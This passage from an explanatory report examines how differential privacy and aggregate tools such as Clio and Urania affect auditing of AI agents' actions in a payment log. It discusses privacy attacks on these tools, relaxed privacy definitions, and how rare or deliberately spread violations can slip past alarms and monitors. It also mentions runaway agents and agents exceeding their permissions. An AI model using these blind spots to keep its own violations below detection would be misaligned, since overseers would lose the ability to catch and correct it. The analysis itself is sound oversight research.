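The requirements at ε = 1 differ by a factor of about seven, depending on what the auditor asks. All of them allow about a 1% chance of missing the problem:

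| Question | Distinct units that must be affected |
|---|---|
| One count, checked once | 8 actions or firms |
| Daily counts for a year, each action protected | 14 actions in one day |
| Daily counts for a year, each firm protected, using AboveThreshold | About 58 firms in one day |
| New categories of failure, each firm protected, δ = one in a million | 19 firms with the same failure |

The faulty update passes all of these tests if most of the 500 firms overpay on the same day. If the overpayments are spread evenly over a 30-day month, only about 17 firms are affected each day. The daily firm-level alarm would probably miss so few, but a single count at the end of the month would easily detect the overpayments.

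Someone who knows the threshold can exploit it. Suppose a thief tricks the agents of 20 firms into one bad payment each month, and the auditor's alarm has only a twentieth of the monthly budget, or ε = 0.05. The 20 violations can raise the chance of an alarm from 1% to at most 2.7%, so the thief could continue for months with little risk from that alarm.

Counting over longer periods makes slow, repeated violations like this one easier to detect. If each action is the unit of privacy, the curator can replace twelve monthly counts with one yearly count at the same ε, because each action still enters only one count. The thief's 240 payments over the year are then well above the 157 needed. Even one bad transfer a month, or 12 in a year, is enough for a reliable alarm if the yearly count uses ε = 1. But at least eight transfers must happen before an alarm can be that reliable, and by then the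 first is seven months old and the bank may no longer be able to recover it.

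## What aggregate monitoring of AI use shows and what it drops

AI companies already run systems that summarise how people use their models, and tests of these systems show what happens to rare conduct. Anthropic's Clio protects privacy through several layers of practical safeguards, with no formal guarantee, while Google's Urania uses differential privacy. Both describe groups of conversations and leave out small groups.

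### How Clio works

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, now calls Clio "Anthropic Insights". Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that lets analysts learn what people do with Claude without reading their conversations:

1. Attribute extraction: a model records chosen attributes of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. Ordinary code computes simpler attributes, such as the number of messages.
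2. Clustering: the system turns each task description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups descriptions whose numbers are close.
3. Removal of small clusters: Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. Summaries: a model reads a sample of the descriptions in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
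5. Automated privacy check: a model reads the summaries and removes any cluster whose summary contains private information.

Processing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost about $49. In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the correct category out of 20 broad categories.

Tamkin and colleagues also had a model look for private information at each stage of processing 5,000 real conversations. It found some in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the extracted descriptions and none of the final summaries. They did not use differential privacy, which they consider difficult to apply to detailed written descriptions. Their evidence of privacy therefore depends on a model's judgement, and that model could easily miss the same things as the models it was checking.

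### Finding misuse with Clio

Clio has uncovered misuse that was invisible in any single conversation. In one cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No individual request broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to abuse the service, and Anthropic removed them. In another cluster, many accounts used the same complicated prompt for sexually explicit role-play. Clio also led investigators to accounts reselling access to Claude.

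Authorised staff can trace a cluster back to the accounts behind it. Anthropic's public announcement of the system, *Clio* (2024), gives the example of a cluster about misleading campaign fundraising emails, which could lead the Trust and Safety team to review individual accounts. People make the enforcement decisions, and Anthropic does not act automatically on a cluster alone.

But these safety runs, unlike the research runs, skip the removal of small clusters and the automated privacy check, and their results can be linked to accounts. Clio's successes against misuse therefore give good reason to look at patterns across accounts, but they are weak evidence that a privacy-protected summary would have been enough to catch it.

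Clio also exposed weaknesses in the separate classifiers that Anthropic uses to flag individual conversations. Tamkin and colleagues compared how often the classifiers flagged each cluster with how concerning a model judged its conversations to be. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit material, and wrongly flagged résumé advice and combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons. Aggregates could be very useful for auditing agents in the same way, because a comparison across clusters might reveal a whole class of violations that a detector fails to flag.

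Rare events remain a problem even without the privacy protections. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations, and that it can't prove a behaviour is absent.

Suppose the payment service ran a system like Clio on its log. The unauthorised transfer looks like an ordinary supplier payment, so it would probably land in a large cluster of supplier payments. If that cluster had 1,000 actions and the summarising model read 50 of them, it would have a 5% chance of reading the transfer. Even if it did, its task would be to describe what the 50 actions had in common. If the transfer were strange enough to form its own cluster, step 3 of a research run would remove it. A safety run would keep it, but staff would have to notice its cluster among possibly thousands of others.

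### What Urania's guarantee costs

Liu and colleagues built Urania to produce similar summaries with a formal DP guarantee. A differentially private algorithm chooses the cluster centres, and the system assigns each conversation to the nearest one. It then adds noise to each cluster's size and skips any cluster whose noisy size is below a threshold. For each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords per sampled conversation from a fixed list. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and writes the summary using only the keywords with the highest noisy counts.

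The noise makes little difference to the size test. At the ε = 1 that Liu and colleagues used for this step, a cluster of 45 conversations would pass a threshold of 50 only about 0.5% of the time, and a cluster of one would practically never pass. The test therefore works much like Clio's fixed minimum.

A rare conversation inside a large cluster is also unlikely to show up in the summary. Each conversation can contribute five keywords, so at ε = 1 for the keyword step, the noise on each count has scale 5, while a keyword that appears in a single conversation raises its count by only 1. Urania can also describe things that nobody discussed, because an empty cluster that passes the size test by chance gets random keywords.

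Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured how many topics found by a simplified, non-private version of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries. They also asked a language model which system's summary better described a randomly chosen conversation.

| Privacy setting | Total ε | Share of topics covered | Comparisons in which the evaluator preferred Urania |
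|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 17 | 0.723 | 62% |
| Low | 14 | 0.461 | 65% |
| Medium | 8 | 0.271 | 69% |
| High | 5 | 0.078 | 64% |

The totals include ε = 1 for creating the keyword list. With no privacy noise, Urania covered 90.7% of the topics, so most of the loss came from the noise. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strongest. Even the "high" setting has a total ε of 5, which is weak protection.

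An evaluator could prefer summaries that left out 92% of the topics because it only judged how well each summary fitted a randomly chosen conversation, which is usually about something common. Liu and colleagues suggest that a few general keywords can make a summary more focused. When an evaluator scored the summaries separately on a scale from 1 to 5, both systems averaged below 1.4, so the preference may only mean that one poor summary was slightly better than another.

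The loss was also uneven. Between the two weakest settings, the number of clusters fell by 11%, but topic coverage fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the private clustering algorithm systematically excludes certain kinds of conversation, but they could not determine which topics it missed. This is a serious problem for auditing because an auditor has to know that a system misses refunds, for example, before they can check refunds another way.

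Clio and Urania would also differ on one of the payment service's two larger failures. Suppose the bad transfers form their own cluster and each happens in a separate session, treated here as a conversation. Both systems could report the faulty update, which affected 500 firms. A Clio research run would drop the runaway agent's 500 transfers because they all came from one account. Urania could report them because its size test and its guarantee both apply to single conversations, not whole firms.

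### Larger samples and fixed categories

Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, used Urania to study how people generate and edit images with Google's Gemini. Their November 2026 study grouped 2.1 million conversations into roughly 800 clusters, with a total ε of at most 0.04 for all the aggregate statistics. The large sample made it practical to use far stronger privacy than in the original tests.

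The researchers could report, for example, how often people in each cluster asked to remove an object or change the lighting. But they were studying common uses, and they left out conversations that fitted none of their categories. For additional privacy, they also left out clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. A single yes-or-no alarm that used the whole ε of 0.04 would still need about 196 affected conversations to keep the rates of false alarms and missed violations at 1% each.

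The semantic plans that Razeghi proposed in September 2026 use a list of concepts fixed in advance, so they don't need to discover clusters privately. But a plan includes only a limited number of those concepts, chosen for their high noisy totals, so it would usually leave out a rare violation. A report that never mentions the violation could still pass every automatic check, because the checker compares the written report with the released plan, not with the original records.

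In *SHIP*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) try to recover the rare categories. Their system first discovers categories privately, then prompts a language model to use its general knowledge to suggest others that the data might contain. It sorts the records into the combined list of categories and publishes a synthetic table that approximately preserves the main statistics. On a public chat dataset, the system's answers to factual questions were on average 12.7 percentage points more accurate than those of the strongest earlier method.

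For the payment service, the language model might suggest "payment to changed bank details" even if too few firms had the problem for private discovery to find it. The auditor would then know to ask about it. But the table's count of such payments would still be noisy, so the auditor couldn't tell one from none. Chen and colleagues restrict their work to questions about whole datasets, and call retrieving information from individual records "inherently less compatible with privacy".

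### What can leak without a formal guarantee

Clio's practical safeguards may seem like a better choice than DP, given how much DP drops. Early tests suggested that the difference in privacy was small. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) reports an attack designed to detect whether a particular sensitive conversation was in the data. The attack scored 0.58 against the simplified version of Clio and 0.53 against Urania, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

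*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports a stronger attack that did much better. The test used a local copy of Clio and synthetic medical conversations mixed with 1,000 real ones from a public dataset. The attacker knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn their disease. The attack extracted the disease in up to 65% of cases, and when it named a disease, it was almost always right. Guessing from those three facts alone was right 22% of the time.

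The 65% figure is for a copy of Clio running on Qwen models. With Claude models, for which Anthropic designed the prompts, the figure was 17%. It also fell with larger datasets: when the attacker knew five symptoms, the attack succeeded against Claude models in 26% of cases with 1,000 conversations and 2% with 100,000. A large sample is therefore much safer on average, but 2% is still a high rate for disclosing medical histories.

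Annamalai and colleagues ran Clio's automated privacy check on 163 cluster summaries that had revealed a disease, and it flagged none of them. More than half received the best possible privacy rating. The explanations it gave were that the summaries contained no names or addresses and that details such as age and gender were common, although together those details were enough to identify the person.

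They also attacked a version of Urania. At ε = 25, when the attack named a disease, it was right only 15% to 51% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 100% for Clio in the same test. At ε = 50, the range was 58% to 100%. Kairouz also co-authored Urania, so he is not a neutral party, but the results fit the theory. An ε of 50 provides almost no formal protection, and the guarantee at 25, though still very weak, made the attack much less reliable.

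Simpler leaks are easier to prevent. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted unique strings, such as invented email addresses, in 3,000 synthetic conversations. When the cluster summaries quoted example conversations, 50 of the 52 clusters containing planted strings leaked at least one. Publishing only clusters with at least 25 conversations, and deleting text that looked like an identifier, stopped all the measured leaks. However, the deletion rules included patterns written to match the planted strings, which makes this result less impressive. The study also did not test Clio, whose summaries are not supposed to quote conversations.

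Mehta's safeguards reduced the number of published clusters from 54 to 32, a loss of 41%. The 22 missing clusters had contained only about 7% of the planted strings, which suggests that they held a similarly small share of the conversations. An auditor looking for unusual conduct should care more about the share of clusters lost than the share of conversations lost.

### Anthropic's reply and the outside audit

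Annamalai and colleagues say that Anthropic responded promptly when they reported the attack. It commented on how feasible the attack was, acknowledged the overall risk and described possible defences, including better filtering of sensitive content and tighter limits on access to Clio.

In August 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies of Claude use. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations, and the researchers saw only aggregated results. Anthropic's staff first reviewed every open-ended cluster and altered or removed less than 5% in each study, mostly to avoid revealing how users got around its safeguards.

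Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a privacy audit of the published results. A team at Imperial College London had two weeks to try to identify users and could not identify anyone, but it did link one cluster to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, which will also make rare conduct harder to see.

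The audit does not settle the dispute over CLIOPATRA. That attack works only if the attacker's own conversations are in the analysed data, while Anthropic's threat model assumes an outsider who works only from published results. Anthropic considered planted conversations and judged them possible but far too difficult for the likely reward. It publishes a study's dates only afterwards, random sampling would have to select the planted conversations, and both software and people review the results.

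Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances could know a study's design, and that malicious users already send Claude very large numbers of conversations. Anthropic's argument is reasonable for a one-off study of everyday chats, but it depends on attackers having little to gain. They may have more to gain from a payment log full of commercial secrets, and anyone who sends a firm an invoice can put text in front of its agent.

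Exact percentages can also reveal a category that the system has suppressed for being too small. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% show medium, so the remaining conversation must show high frustration. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy harm unless it helps to identify someone. If the suppressed category were "unauthorised transfer", the auditor would have detected a single violation from the totals alone. DP would prevent this by adding noise to the percentages.

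### From conversations to agent actions

Most of this evidence is about conversations, and agent sessions may be harder to summarise. Clio assigns each conversation to one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. An agent session with 40 normal payments and one bad one would probably end up in a cluster about paying invoices. In Tamkin and colleagues' manual checks, summaries of long conversations sometimes left out part of what the user had asked for but usually kept the more harmful requests. That helps when the harm is obvious from the text, but a transfer to the wrong account may look harmless unless the model also has information about who was allowed to approve it.

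Anthropic has used Clio on agents at least twice. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and it then ran Clio on a large sample of computer-use sessions to look for unexpected risks. Tamkin and colleagues say this helped the company improve its safeguards and act against accounts that broke its rules, but they don't say how many violations Clio found or missed.

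In the 2026 pilot, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, studied about 250,000 sessions of the coding agent Claude Code. The preliminary results suggest that newer models save users more time. The study was designed to measure productivity, so it provides little evidence about how often agents exceed their permissions. It also excluded business and developer-interface customers, the groups most like the payment service.

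An auditor could ask the same tool how often agents break rules, but the answer would depend heavily on how the question was worded. Anthropic warns that if a question makes Claude name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however minor. The cluster descriptions can then exaggerate further, for example by describing agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic strongly advises against using these clusters to measure how common harms are. It recommends measuring this by sorting conversations into fixed categories, including "nothing notable", and using the clusters to understand what each category contains.

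An advantage of agent logs is that ordinary code can detect some violations, such as a payment above a limit or a transfer with no recorded approval. If the log records the permissions, the service could count these violations without using a model to interpret a conversation. Showing what happened in a particular session would still require exporting evidence about that session.

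## Guarantees that protect only those who did nothing wrong

Ordinary differential privacy protects the unauthorised transfer as strongly as it protects the 999,999 compliant actions in the payment service's log. The firms never asked for this, and it happens only because the definition covers every record. Several researchers have proposed weaker definitions that keep the guarantee for only some records, so that a curator could report a wrongdoer exactly without exposing anyone else.

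How well this works depends on what makes a record suspicious. Sometimes a rule can identify a suspicious record from its contents alone, such as a transfer with no recorded approval. Other records stand out only when compared with the rest of the log, so a label on one record can reveal facts about others.

### Protecting everyone except the targets

*Private algorithms for the protected in social network search* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2016) studies how to search a network of contacts for terrorists, or for people with a dangerous infection. These people are the targets, and everyone else in the network belongs to a protected group. Each person's private data is their list of contacts. Investigators don't know in advance who is a target, but they can check one person at a time, at some cost, through surveillance or a medical test.

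Protected differential privacy differs from standard differential privacy only in which datasets count as neighbours. Two networks are neighbours if they have the same targets and differ only in the contacts of one protected person. The usual e^ε inequality must hold for every such pair. The definition does not limit what a release can reveal about who is a target or about contacts between two targets. It still covers contacts between a target and a protected person, because those contacts are also part of the protected person's data.

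The same idea applies to a log if two logs count as neighbours when they differ only in the contents of one action, which is compliant in both. The curator checks every action against the rule and publishes an exact list of the violations. Replacing one compliant action with another doesn't change this list, so the release satisfies the definition with ε = 0. The curator can therefore name the bad transfer every time with no privacy loss for the compliant firms, whereas ordinary DP required an ε of at least 13.7 to name it 90% of the time.

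Kearns and colleagues point out that investigators could take this shortcut in networks too, by checking everybody and listing the targets. They reject it because checking everybody may cost too much and because subjecting a whole population to background checks may be indefensible. Both objections are much weaker for a payment log, because the curator already holds it and can check it by code without anyone reading it.

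The shortcut works only if each record can be checked against the rule separately. Suppose the rule forbids paying the same invoice twice. A flag on the second payment reveals that the first exists, although the first was compliant. If the first payment had been for a different invoice, the second would not be flagged. The list of violations therefore depends on a compliant record, so ε is no longer zero.

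### Searching when each check is expensive

Some violations can't be confirmed by code. An investigator may have to read a firm's emails or ask a bookkeeper what she meant to approve, and nobody can do that for a million actions. The search algorithm from Kearns and colleagues is designed for this situation. It starts from one known target and uses people's contacts to decide whom to check next:

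1. Check everyone in contact with a confirmed target. When this turns up a new target, check that person's contacts as well, and continue until there is nobody left to check.
2. To find a separate group of targets, give every unchecked person a score, such as the number of contacts they share with the confirmed targets. Add Laplace noise to each score, then check people from the highest noisy score down until another target turns up.
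3. Return to step 1 with the new target.

The output is a list of confirmed targets. Step 1 needs no noise because it finds everyone linked to the first target through a chain of other targets, and the protected people's contacts don't affect that result. Step 2 does need noise. Suppose one innocent supplier has done business with two gangs of payment thieves that never deal with each other. If investigators went straight from the first gang to the second, an observer could guess that somebody connected them, and perhaps who.

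Each new group adds ε to the privacy loss, so finding k groups gives a total loss of (k − 1)ε, however many people the investigators check. In the experiments, the noise had scale 20 and one protected person could change a score by at most 1, so each new group added 0.05. Kearns and colleagues report the privacy loss as a "risk multiplier", e raised to the total ε. This multiplier stayed below 2 throughout, which by their formula corresponds to at most 14 groups.

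They tested the search on real networks of film actors and scientific co-authors, but simulated which members were targets. In the actor network, which had 235,710 people, the private search found almost as many targets as an exact one when most targets belonged to one large group, and the risk multiplier levelled off at about 1.17. When the targets were spread across many small groups, both searches mostly examined people who were not targets. Both found few targets, and the private search found slightly fewer.

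The guarantee covers what an observer can infer from the list of targets, but not what investigators see while checking innocent people. Kearns and colleagues call the latter intrusion, a term from the legal scholar Daniel Solove. Adding noise in step 2 makes the list less revealing but increases intrusion, because investigators check more people who have done nothing wrong. Checking everybody gives ε = 0 and the most intrusion possible.

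The model also requires that outsiders can't see the checks. Reading records the curator already holds would meet this condition, but phoning a supplier to ask about a payment would not, because the call reveals that the payment looked suspicious.

### Hiding who was compliant

An exact list of violations also reveals that all the other actions were compliant. Protected DP allows this, but in some settings the absence of a record gives away a secret. Doudalis, Kotsoginannis and colleagues (2017), in *One-sided Differential Privacy*, call exploiting such an absence an exclusion attack, and give the example of a building that tracks its occupants and treats only the smokers' lounge as sensitive. If Alice asks where Bob is, and the system answers truthfully for every other room but refuses to answer for the lounge, she can infer from a refusal that Bob is in the lounge.

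Their remedy, one-sided DP, starts with a policy that classifies each record as sensitive or non-sensitive. A dataset's neighbours are the datasets made by replacing one sensitive record with any other record. Replacing a non-sensitive record doesn't create a neighbour, so the relation runs in only one direction. A release can therefore reveal that a record is non-sensitive, but it can't provide strong evidence that a record is sensitive.

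For an audit, compliant actions are the sensitive ones and violations are non-sensitive. Doudalis and colleagues give a simple release rule, which in these terms is:

- Report each violation, in full, with probability 1 − e^(−ε).
- Never report a compliant action.

The mechanism satisfies the definition. A compliant action always produces silence, and a violation produces silence with probability e^(−ε), so the two probabilities differ by a factor of exactly e^ε, the most the definition allows. Only a violation can produce a report, and the definition doesn't restrict reports that a sensitive record could never have produced.

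| ε | Chance of reporting the bad transfer, with no false flags | Highest average chance of naming it under ordinary DP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.00011% |
| 1 | 63% | 0.00027% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.002% |
| 4.6 | 99% | 0.01% |

The improvement comes from dropping one of the two inequalities that limit an alarm under ordinary DP. Let T again be the true-alarm rate, and F the false-alarm rate when a compliant action takes the transfer's place. One-sided DP no longer requires T ≤ e^ε · F, but it keeps

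1 − F ≤ e^ε · (1 − T).

With no false alarms (F = 0), T can be at most 1 − e^(−ε), so no rule does better than the release rule. Allowing a few false alarms hardly helps. At ε = 1, a false-alarm rate of 1% raises the highest possible T from 63.2% to 63.6%, and catching the transfer 90% of the time still requires a false-alarm rate of at least 73%, the same as under ordinary DP. One-sided DP therefore does little for a yes-or-no alarm at ε = 1. It helps far more in picking one record out of a million, where ordinary DP produces a huge number of false flags.

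Repeating the release wastes no privacy budget. Three independent releases at ε = 1 each miss the transfer with probability e^(−1), so all three miss it with probability e^(−3), the same as a single release at ε = 3. Under ordinary DP, repeating a question is much less efficient than asking it once with the whole budget.

The curator can also release a count of violations with noise that only lowers it. At ε = 1, the released count is too low by 1 on average. If the curator releases 499.2, the auditor knows there were at least 500 violations.

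Asif and colleagues object that one-sided DP could still reveal whether a protected record is present. Their example doesn't work because it relies on an output that is certain for one dataset and impossible for its neighbour, and one-sided DP forbids such outputs. A milder version of the objection is correct, since a report proves that the record was not protected, but in an audit that is the report's purpose.

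### Does hiding compliance help anyone?

Bob may not want Alice to know that he is in the smokers' lounge, but few firms would mind an auditor knowing that their payments followed the rules, and most would be glad. One-sided DP uses randomness to hide that a firm followed the rules, and at ε = 1 this leaves 37% of violations unreported. In the month of the faulty update, the auditor would learn about roughly 316 of the 500 overpayments, and the other 184 firms might never hear that they had lost money.

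One-sided DP could also hurt someone who did nothing wrong. Suppose that after a supplier complains, the auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a bookkeeper's payment broke the rules. The payment was compliant, so the curator reports nothing. With exact flags, the auditor would then know that the payment was compliant. Under one-sided DP at ε = 1, the auditor's estimate falls only to 27%.

Hiding compliance matters more when a rule forbids so much that few actions comply with it. If a firm's agents may pay only hospitals on Sundays, anyone who knows that the firm made a payment last Sunday can infer from the absence of a flag that the money went to a hospital. Most rules in a payment log forbid far less, such as paying without approval or exceeding the spending cap. For these, an exact list of violations is more useful to the auditor and almost as private for everyone not on it.

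One-sided DP works better for studying violations than for dealing with each one. If 20,000 actions lacked an approval, a random 63% of them would be more than enough to find the common causes. Doudalis and colleagues tested a similar use on nine months of Wi-Fi records from a university building. Classifiers trained on the released records were nearly as accurate as ones trained without privacy protection, while a standard DP classifier did little better than one with no access to the data.

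### Guilt by association

The guarantee against exclusion attacks assumes that an observer knows of no connection between the record and the others. In *Privacy Leakage over Dependent Attributes in One-Sided Differential Privacy* (2021), Lee and Smith show that when records are related, withholding one also shifts the odds for the related records, and publishing one can shift them much further.

Suppose a firm makes two payments in a week. About 1% of payments break a rule, but when one of the firm's two payments does, the other does too 90% of the time. If the curator flags the first payment, the chance that the second is also a violation rises from 1% to 90%, even though the second may be compliant. The size of this increase doesn't depend on ε, so the curator can't reduce it by choosing a stricter setting, only by flagging less often.

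An exact list of violations has the same effect. That may be acceptable, because the auditor has a good reason to look at the firm's other payments after a flag. But the promise that "no compliant action is reported" is then weaker than it sounds, especially for a firm whose agent runs the same software as an agent that has just misbehaved. A flagged record may also name parties who did nothing wrong, including the firm that lost the money.

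### When a label depends on other records

So far, a rule could classify each record without looking at any other, but a rule cannot classify anomalies this way. Kearns and colleagues left this case open, asking whether anyone could give the protected group rigorous guarantees when its membership depends on people's private data.

Asif and colleagues study this problem using a common definition, under which a record is an anomaly if at most β records, counting itself, lie within a distance r of it. Suppose β is 10 and r is $1,000. A competitor knows about ten payments of roughly $30,000 and wants to find out whether Firm X made an eleventh. It asks whether one of the ten is an anomaly. If the answer is yes, Firm X made no such payment. If the answer is no, there must be at least one more payment of that size, and Firm X is the likely source. Either answer reveals something about Firm X, even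 though the question was about somebody else's record.

Asif and colleagues let the protected group depend on the data, but leave a margin of safety around it. A list of protected records fixed in advance would not solve the problem, because the same payment can be normal in one month's log and anomalous in the next. Publishing the list would also reveal what is in the log.

A record is sensitive if adding or removing at most k records could make it a normal member of the dataset. With β = 100 and k = 10, a payment is sensitive if at least 91 payments lie within $1,000 of it. This includes every normal payment and any that narrowly misses being normal. A larger k protects more records.

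Their definition, sensitive privacy, can be pictured as a map in which each possible log is a point and a line joins any two logs that differ by one record. Under ordinary DP, the probability of an output can change by a factor of at most e^ε along each line. Sensitive privacy removes a line if the record that separates the two logs is not sensitive in either of them. The limit still applies along the remaining lines, so if the shortest route between two logs has d lines, the probability of an output can differ by a factor of up to e^(dε). Two logs that differ by a single anomaly may now be many lines apart, so the curator can treat them very differently.

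### How the mechanism answers

Suppose the auditor asks whether one particular payment is an anomaly. The curator works out the correct answer, then calculates a number λ, which is a lower bound on the number of lines between the actual log and the nearest log with the opposite answer. It gives the wrong answer with probability

e^(−ε(λ − 1)) / (1 + e^ε).

For the guarantee to hold, λ must be at least 1 and change by at most 1 along any remaining line. When λ = 1, the formula reduces to 1/(1 + e^ε), the smallest error any ordinary DP procedure can achieve when one record decides the answer.

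Suppose a log contains one $48,000 transfer and every other payment is below $5,000, with β = 100, k = 1 and ε = 0.1. Under ordinary DP, deleting the transfer changes the answer, so λ is 1 and the curator is wrong 47.5% of the time. Sensitive privacy removes the line between the logs with and without the transfer, because no single addition could make a lone $48,000 payment normal. Any remaining route to a log with the opposite answer has at least 100 lines, so the error rate falls to about 1 in 42,000.

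Raising k to 10 increases the error to about 1 in 17,000. At k = 100 the lone transfer becomes sensitive, and the error returns to 47.5%.

This accuracy reduces the privacy of the firm that made the payment. With k = 1, the answer "anomaly" is about 42,000 times as likely when the log includes the transfer as when it doesn't. For that firm and that question, the privacy loss is equivalent to an ε of about 10.6, while the firms with ordinary payments keep ε = 0.1.

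### Experiments on sensitive privacy

Asif and colleagues compared their mechanism at ε = 0.1 with the best possible ordinary DP mechanism for the same question. In one test, they picked random possible records, one for every five in each dataset, and calculated how often each mechanism would mislabel them. Most of these records fell in nearly empty regions, so they counted as anomalies.

| Dataset | Records | β | Error with sensitive privacy | Error with ordinary DP |
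|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card fraud | 284,807 | 1,022 | Practically zero | 0.475 |
| Truck faults | 60,000 | 282 | Practically zero | 0.475 |
| Synthetic | 20,000 | 97 | 0.00003 | 0.475 |
| Mammography | 11,183 | 55 | 0.0022 | 0.475 |
| Thyroid | 3,772 | 18 | 0.087 | 0.475 |

The error shrinks as β grows, and Asif and colleagues chose larger values of β for larger datasets. For an isolated record with β = 18 and k = 1, the formula gives an error of 0.087, matching the result for the thyroid data. The good results on the larger datasets therefore come mostly from a broad definition of an anomaly. With β = 1,022, a transaction counts as anomalous even if 1,000 others closely resemble it.

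These errors measure only whether the private answer matches the exact anomaly label, not how often an anomalous card transaction was fraudulent.

False flags are also a bigger problem than the table suggests. When Asif and colleagues tested all the real records in the thyroid data, the mechanism found 90% of the 61 anomalies, but more than two in three flagged records were normal (a precision of 0.31). That implies about 120 false flags among some 3,700 normal records. The mechanism often mislabels normal records near the boundary because they keep their full protection, and normal records far outnumber anomalies. On the mammography data, precision was 0.20.

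Asking about every record also weakens the privacy guarantee considerably. Asif and colleagues prove that the ε values add up for questions about records that are close together, but not for records more than 2r apart. Every normal record has at least β others within distance r. If all the records are distinct, asking about each one at ε = 0.1 therefore gives a total ε of at least 1.9 for the thyroid data and at least 102 for the credit-card data, and an ε of 102 is too large to protect anyone.

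Asif and colleagues describe their mechanism as a first step. It suits an auditor who wants to know whether a particular payment is unusual. They leave finding all the anomalies in a dataset for later work, so the mechanism can't yet help an auditor who has a million actions and doesn't know which ones to check.

### Unusual is not the same as unauthorised

Sensitive privacy protects typical records, whether or not they are compliant. An unauthorised $900 payment that looks like thousands of others is normal by this definition, so it gets the same protection as an honest payment. A fully approved purchase of a $48,000 machine gets much less protection because it is unusual.

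The runaway agent is a worse case because if it makes 500 similar transfers and β is 100, each transfer has more than 100 others like it, and all 500 count as normal. A thief who knew β could do the same deliberately by making enough similar payments. The guarantee therefore protects misbehaviour that happens often enough, even though frequent misbehaviour should be easier to catch.

An earlier proposal has a different weakness. Bittner, Sarwate and Wright (2018), in *Using Noisy Binary Search for Differentially Private Anomaly Detection*, define neighbouring datasets as ones that both contain the same anomaly and differ in one other record. Their algorithm repeatedly splits the records into two groups, computes a noisy version of the highest anomaly score in each, and uses the results to update the probability that each record is the anomaly. They assume that the data contains exactly one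 anomaly and that known thresholds separate its score from all the others. An auditor rarely knows either. The algorithm cannot output "none", so in a month without violations its best guess would be an innocent action.

### Deciding who loses protection

All these definitions require someone to decide which records deserve less protection. Kearns and colleagues assume that an investigation determines each person's status infallibly, but real checks are sometimes wrong. Besides wasting an investigator's time, wrongly classifying a compliant payment as a violation allows the curator to publish the whole record without adding noise. The mathematical guarantee covers the people the curator has classified as innocent, a group that may include some violators and exclude some innocent people. If the log omits permissions, classifying a payment may also require reading emails or questioning staff,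 which is itself intrusive.

Whoever writes the rule can widen it. Suppose payments above $10,000 require a second approval, and somebody lowers the limit to $1,000. Thousands of routine payments that only one person approved become violations and lose their protection. ε stays the same, so a report that gives only ε would not show this loss.

Several narrow rules can have the same effect as one broad rule. Doudalis and colleagues prove that when a curator makes releases under different policies, the combined guarantee covers only the records that are sensitive under all of them. In an audit, an action that breaks any one rule loses this protection. If each of 20 independent rules catches 1% of actions, about 18% of the log loses the combined guarantee. With 100 such rules, the figure is 63%.

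*Identifying Anomalies while Preserving Privacy* (Asif, Vaidya and Papakonstantinou, 2021) notes that if the definition of "normal" is so strict that no record ever meets it, a mechanism that always gives exact answers satisfies sensitive privacy at any ε. If the definition instead makes every record sensitive, sensitive privacy becomes ordinary DP. The same ε can therefore protect every record or none, depending on the definition. A firm offered such a guarantee should ask to see the definition and find out who can change it.

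### When outliers need more privacy

There is also a case for giving unusual records more protection instead of less. In *Outlier Privacy*, Lui and Pass (2014) propose a version of DP in which a person's ε depends on how much of an outlier they are, since people with rare characteristics can't hide in a crowd. The weakest version in the published paper (2015) offers no explicit protection to people who aren't outliers. It still guarantees a form of DP if the data comes from one of a large class of natural distributions, because other people's records then provide much of the protection.

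Tailored differential privacy lets ε depend on both the record and the rest of the dataset. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* notes that this can either strengthen or weaken the protection of outliers. Asif and colleagues show that sensitive privacy is a special case that weakens it, and add that strengthening it makes outliers even harder to find than under ordinary DP.

Gaikwad (2025) argues in *AlignDP* that rare events in logs of language-model use need extra protection because they are the most identifying and do the most harm if they leak. The design treats any value that makes up less than 1% of a field as rare and publishes no separate figures for it. It applies a form of randomised response to common values, which allows fairly accurate estimates of their frequency.

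In a simulation with 1,000 users, an attacker could learn almost nothing about the rare categories even after 100 queries. Gaikwad describes their protection as equivalent to ε = 0, but the supporting theorem is much weaker than that. It bounds an observer's chance of telling one rare event from another at

e^(−2n(α − μ)²),

where n is the number of samples, α is the 1% threshold and μ is how common the event is. For the simulation's rare categories, at 0.25% each, the bound is 89% with 1,000 samples. Most of the protection seems to come from the simpler step of not publishing figures for rare categories.

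Applied to the payment service, AlignDP would hide from the auditor a type of action that occurs once in a million, whether it was a theft or a lawful payment. The concern for protecting rare records is still reasonable, because an authorised payment of $40,000 to an addiction clinic may be the most sensitive record in the log. A detector based on amounts and recipients could easily rank that payment as more suspicious than the unauthorised transfer. The auditor can tell the two apart only from the record of who approved each payment.

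## Combining noisy totals with exact individual flags

A curator that holds the approval records can check each payment against them without showing either to anyone else. A hybrid design builds on this by releasing noisy totals about the whole log and exact flags about individual suspected violations.
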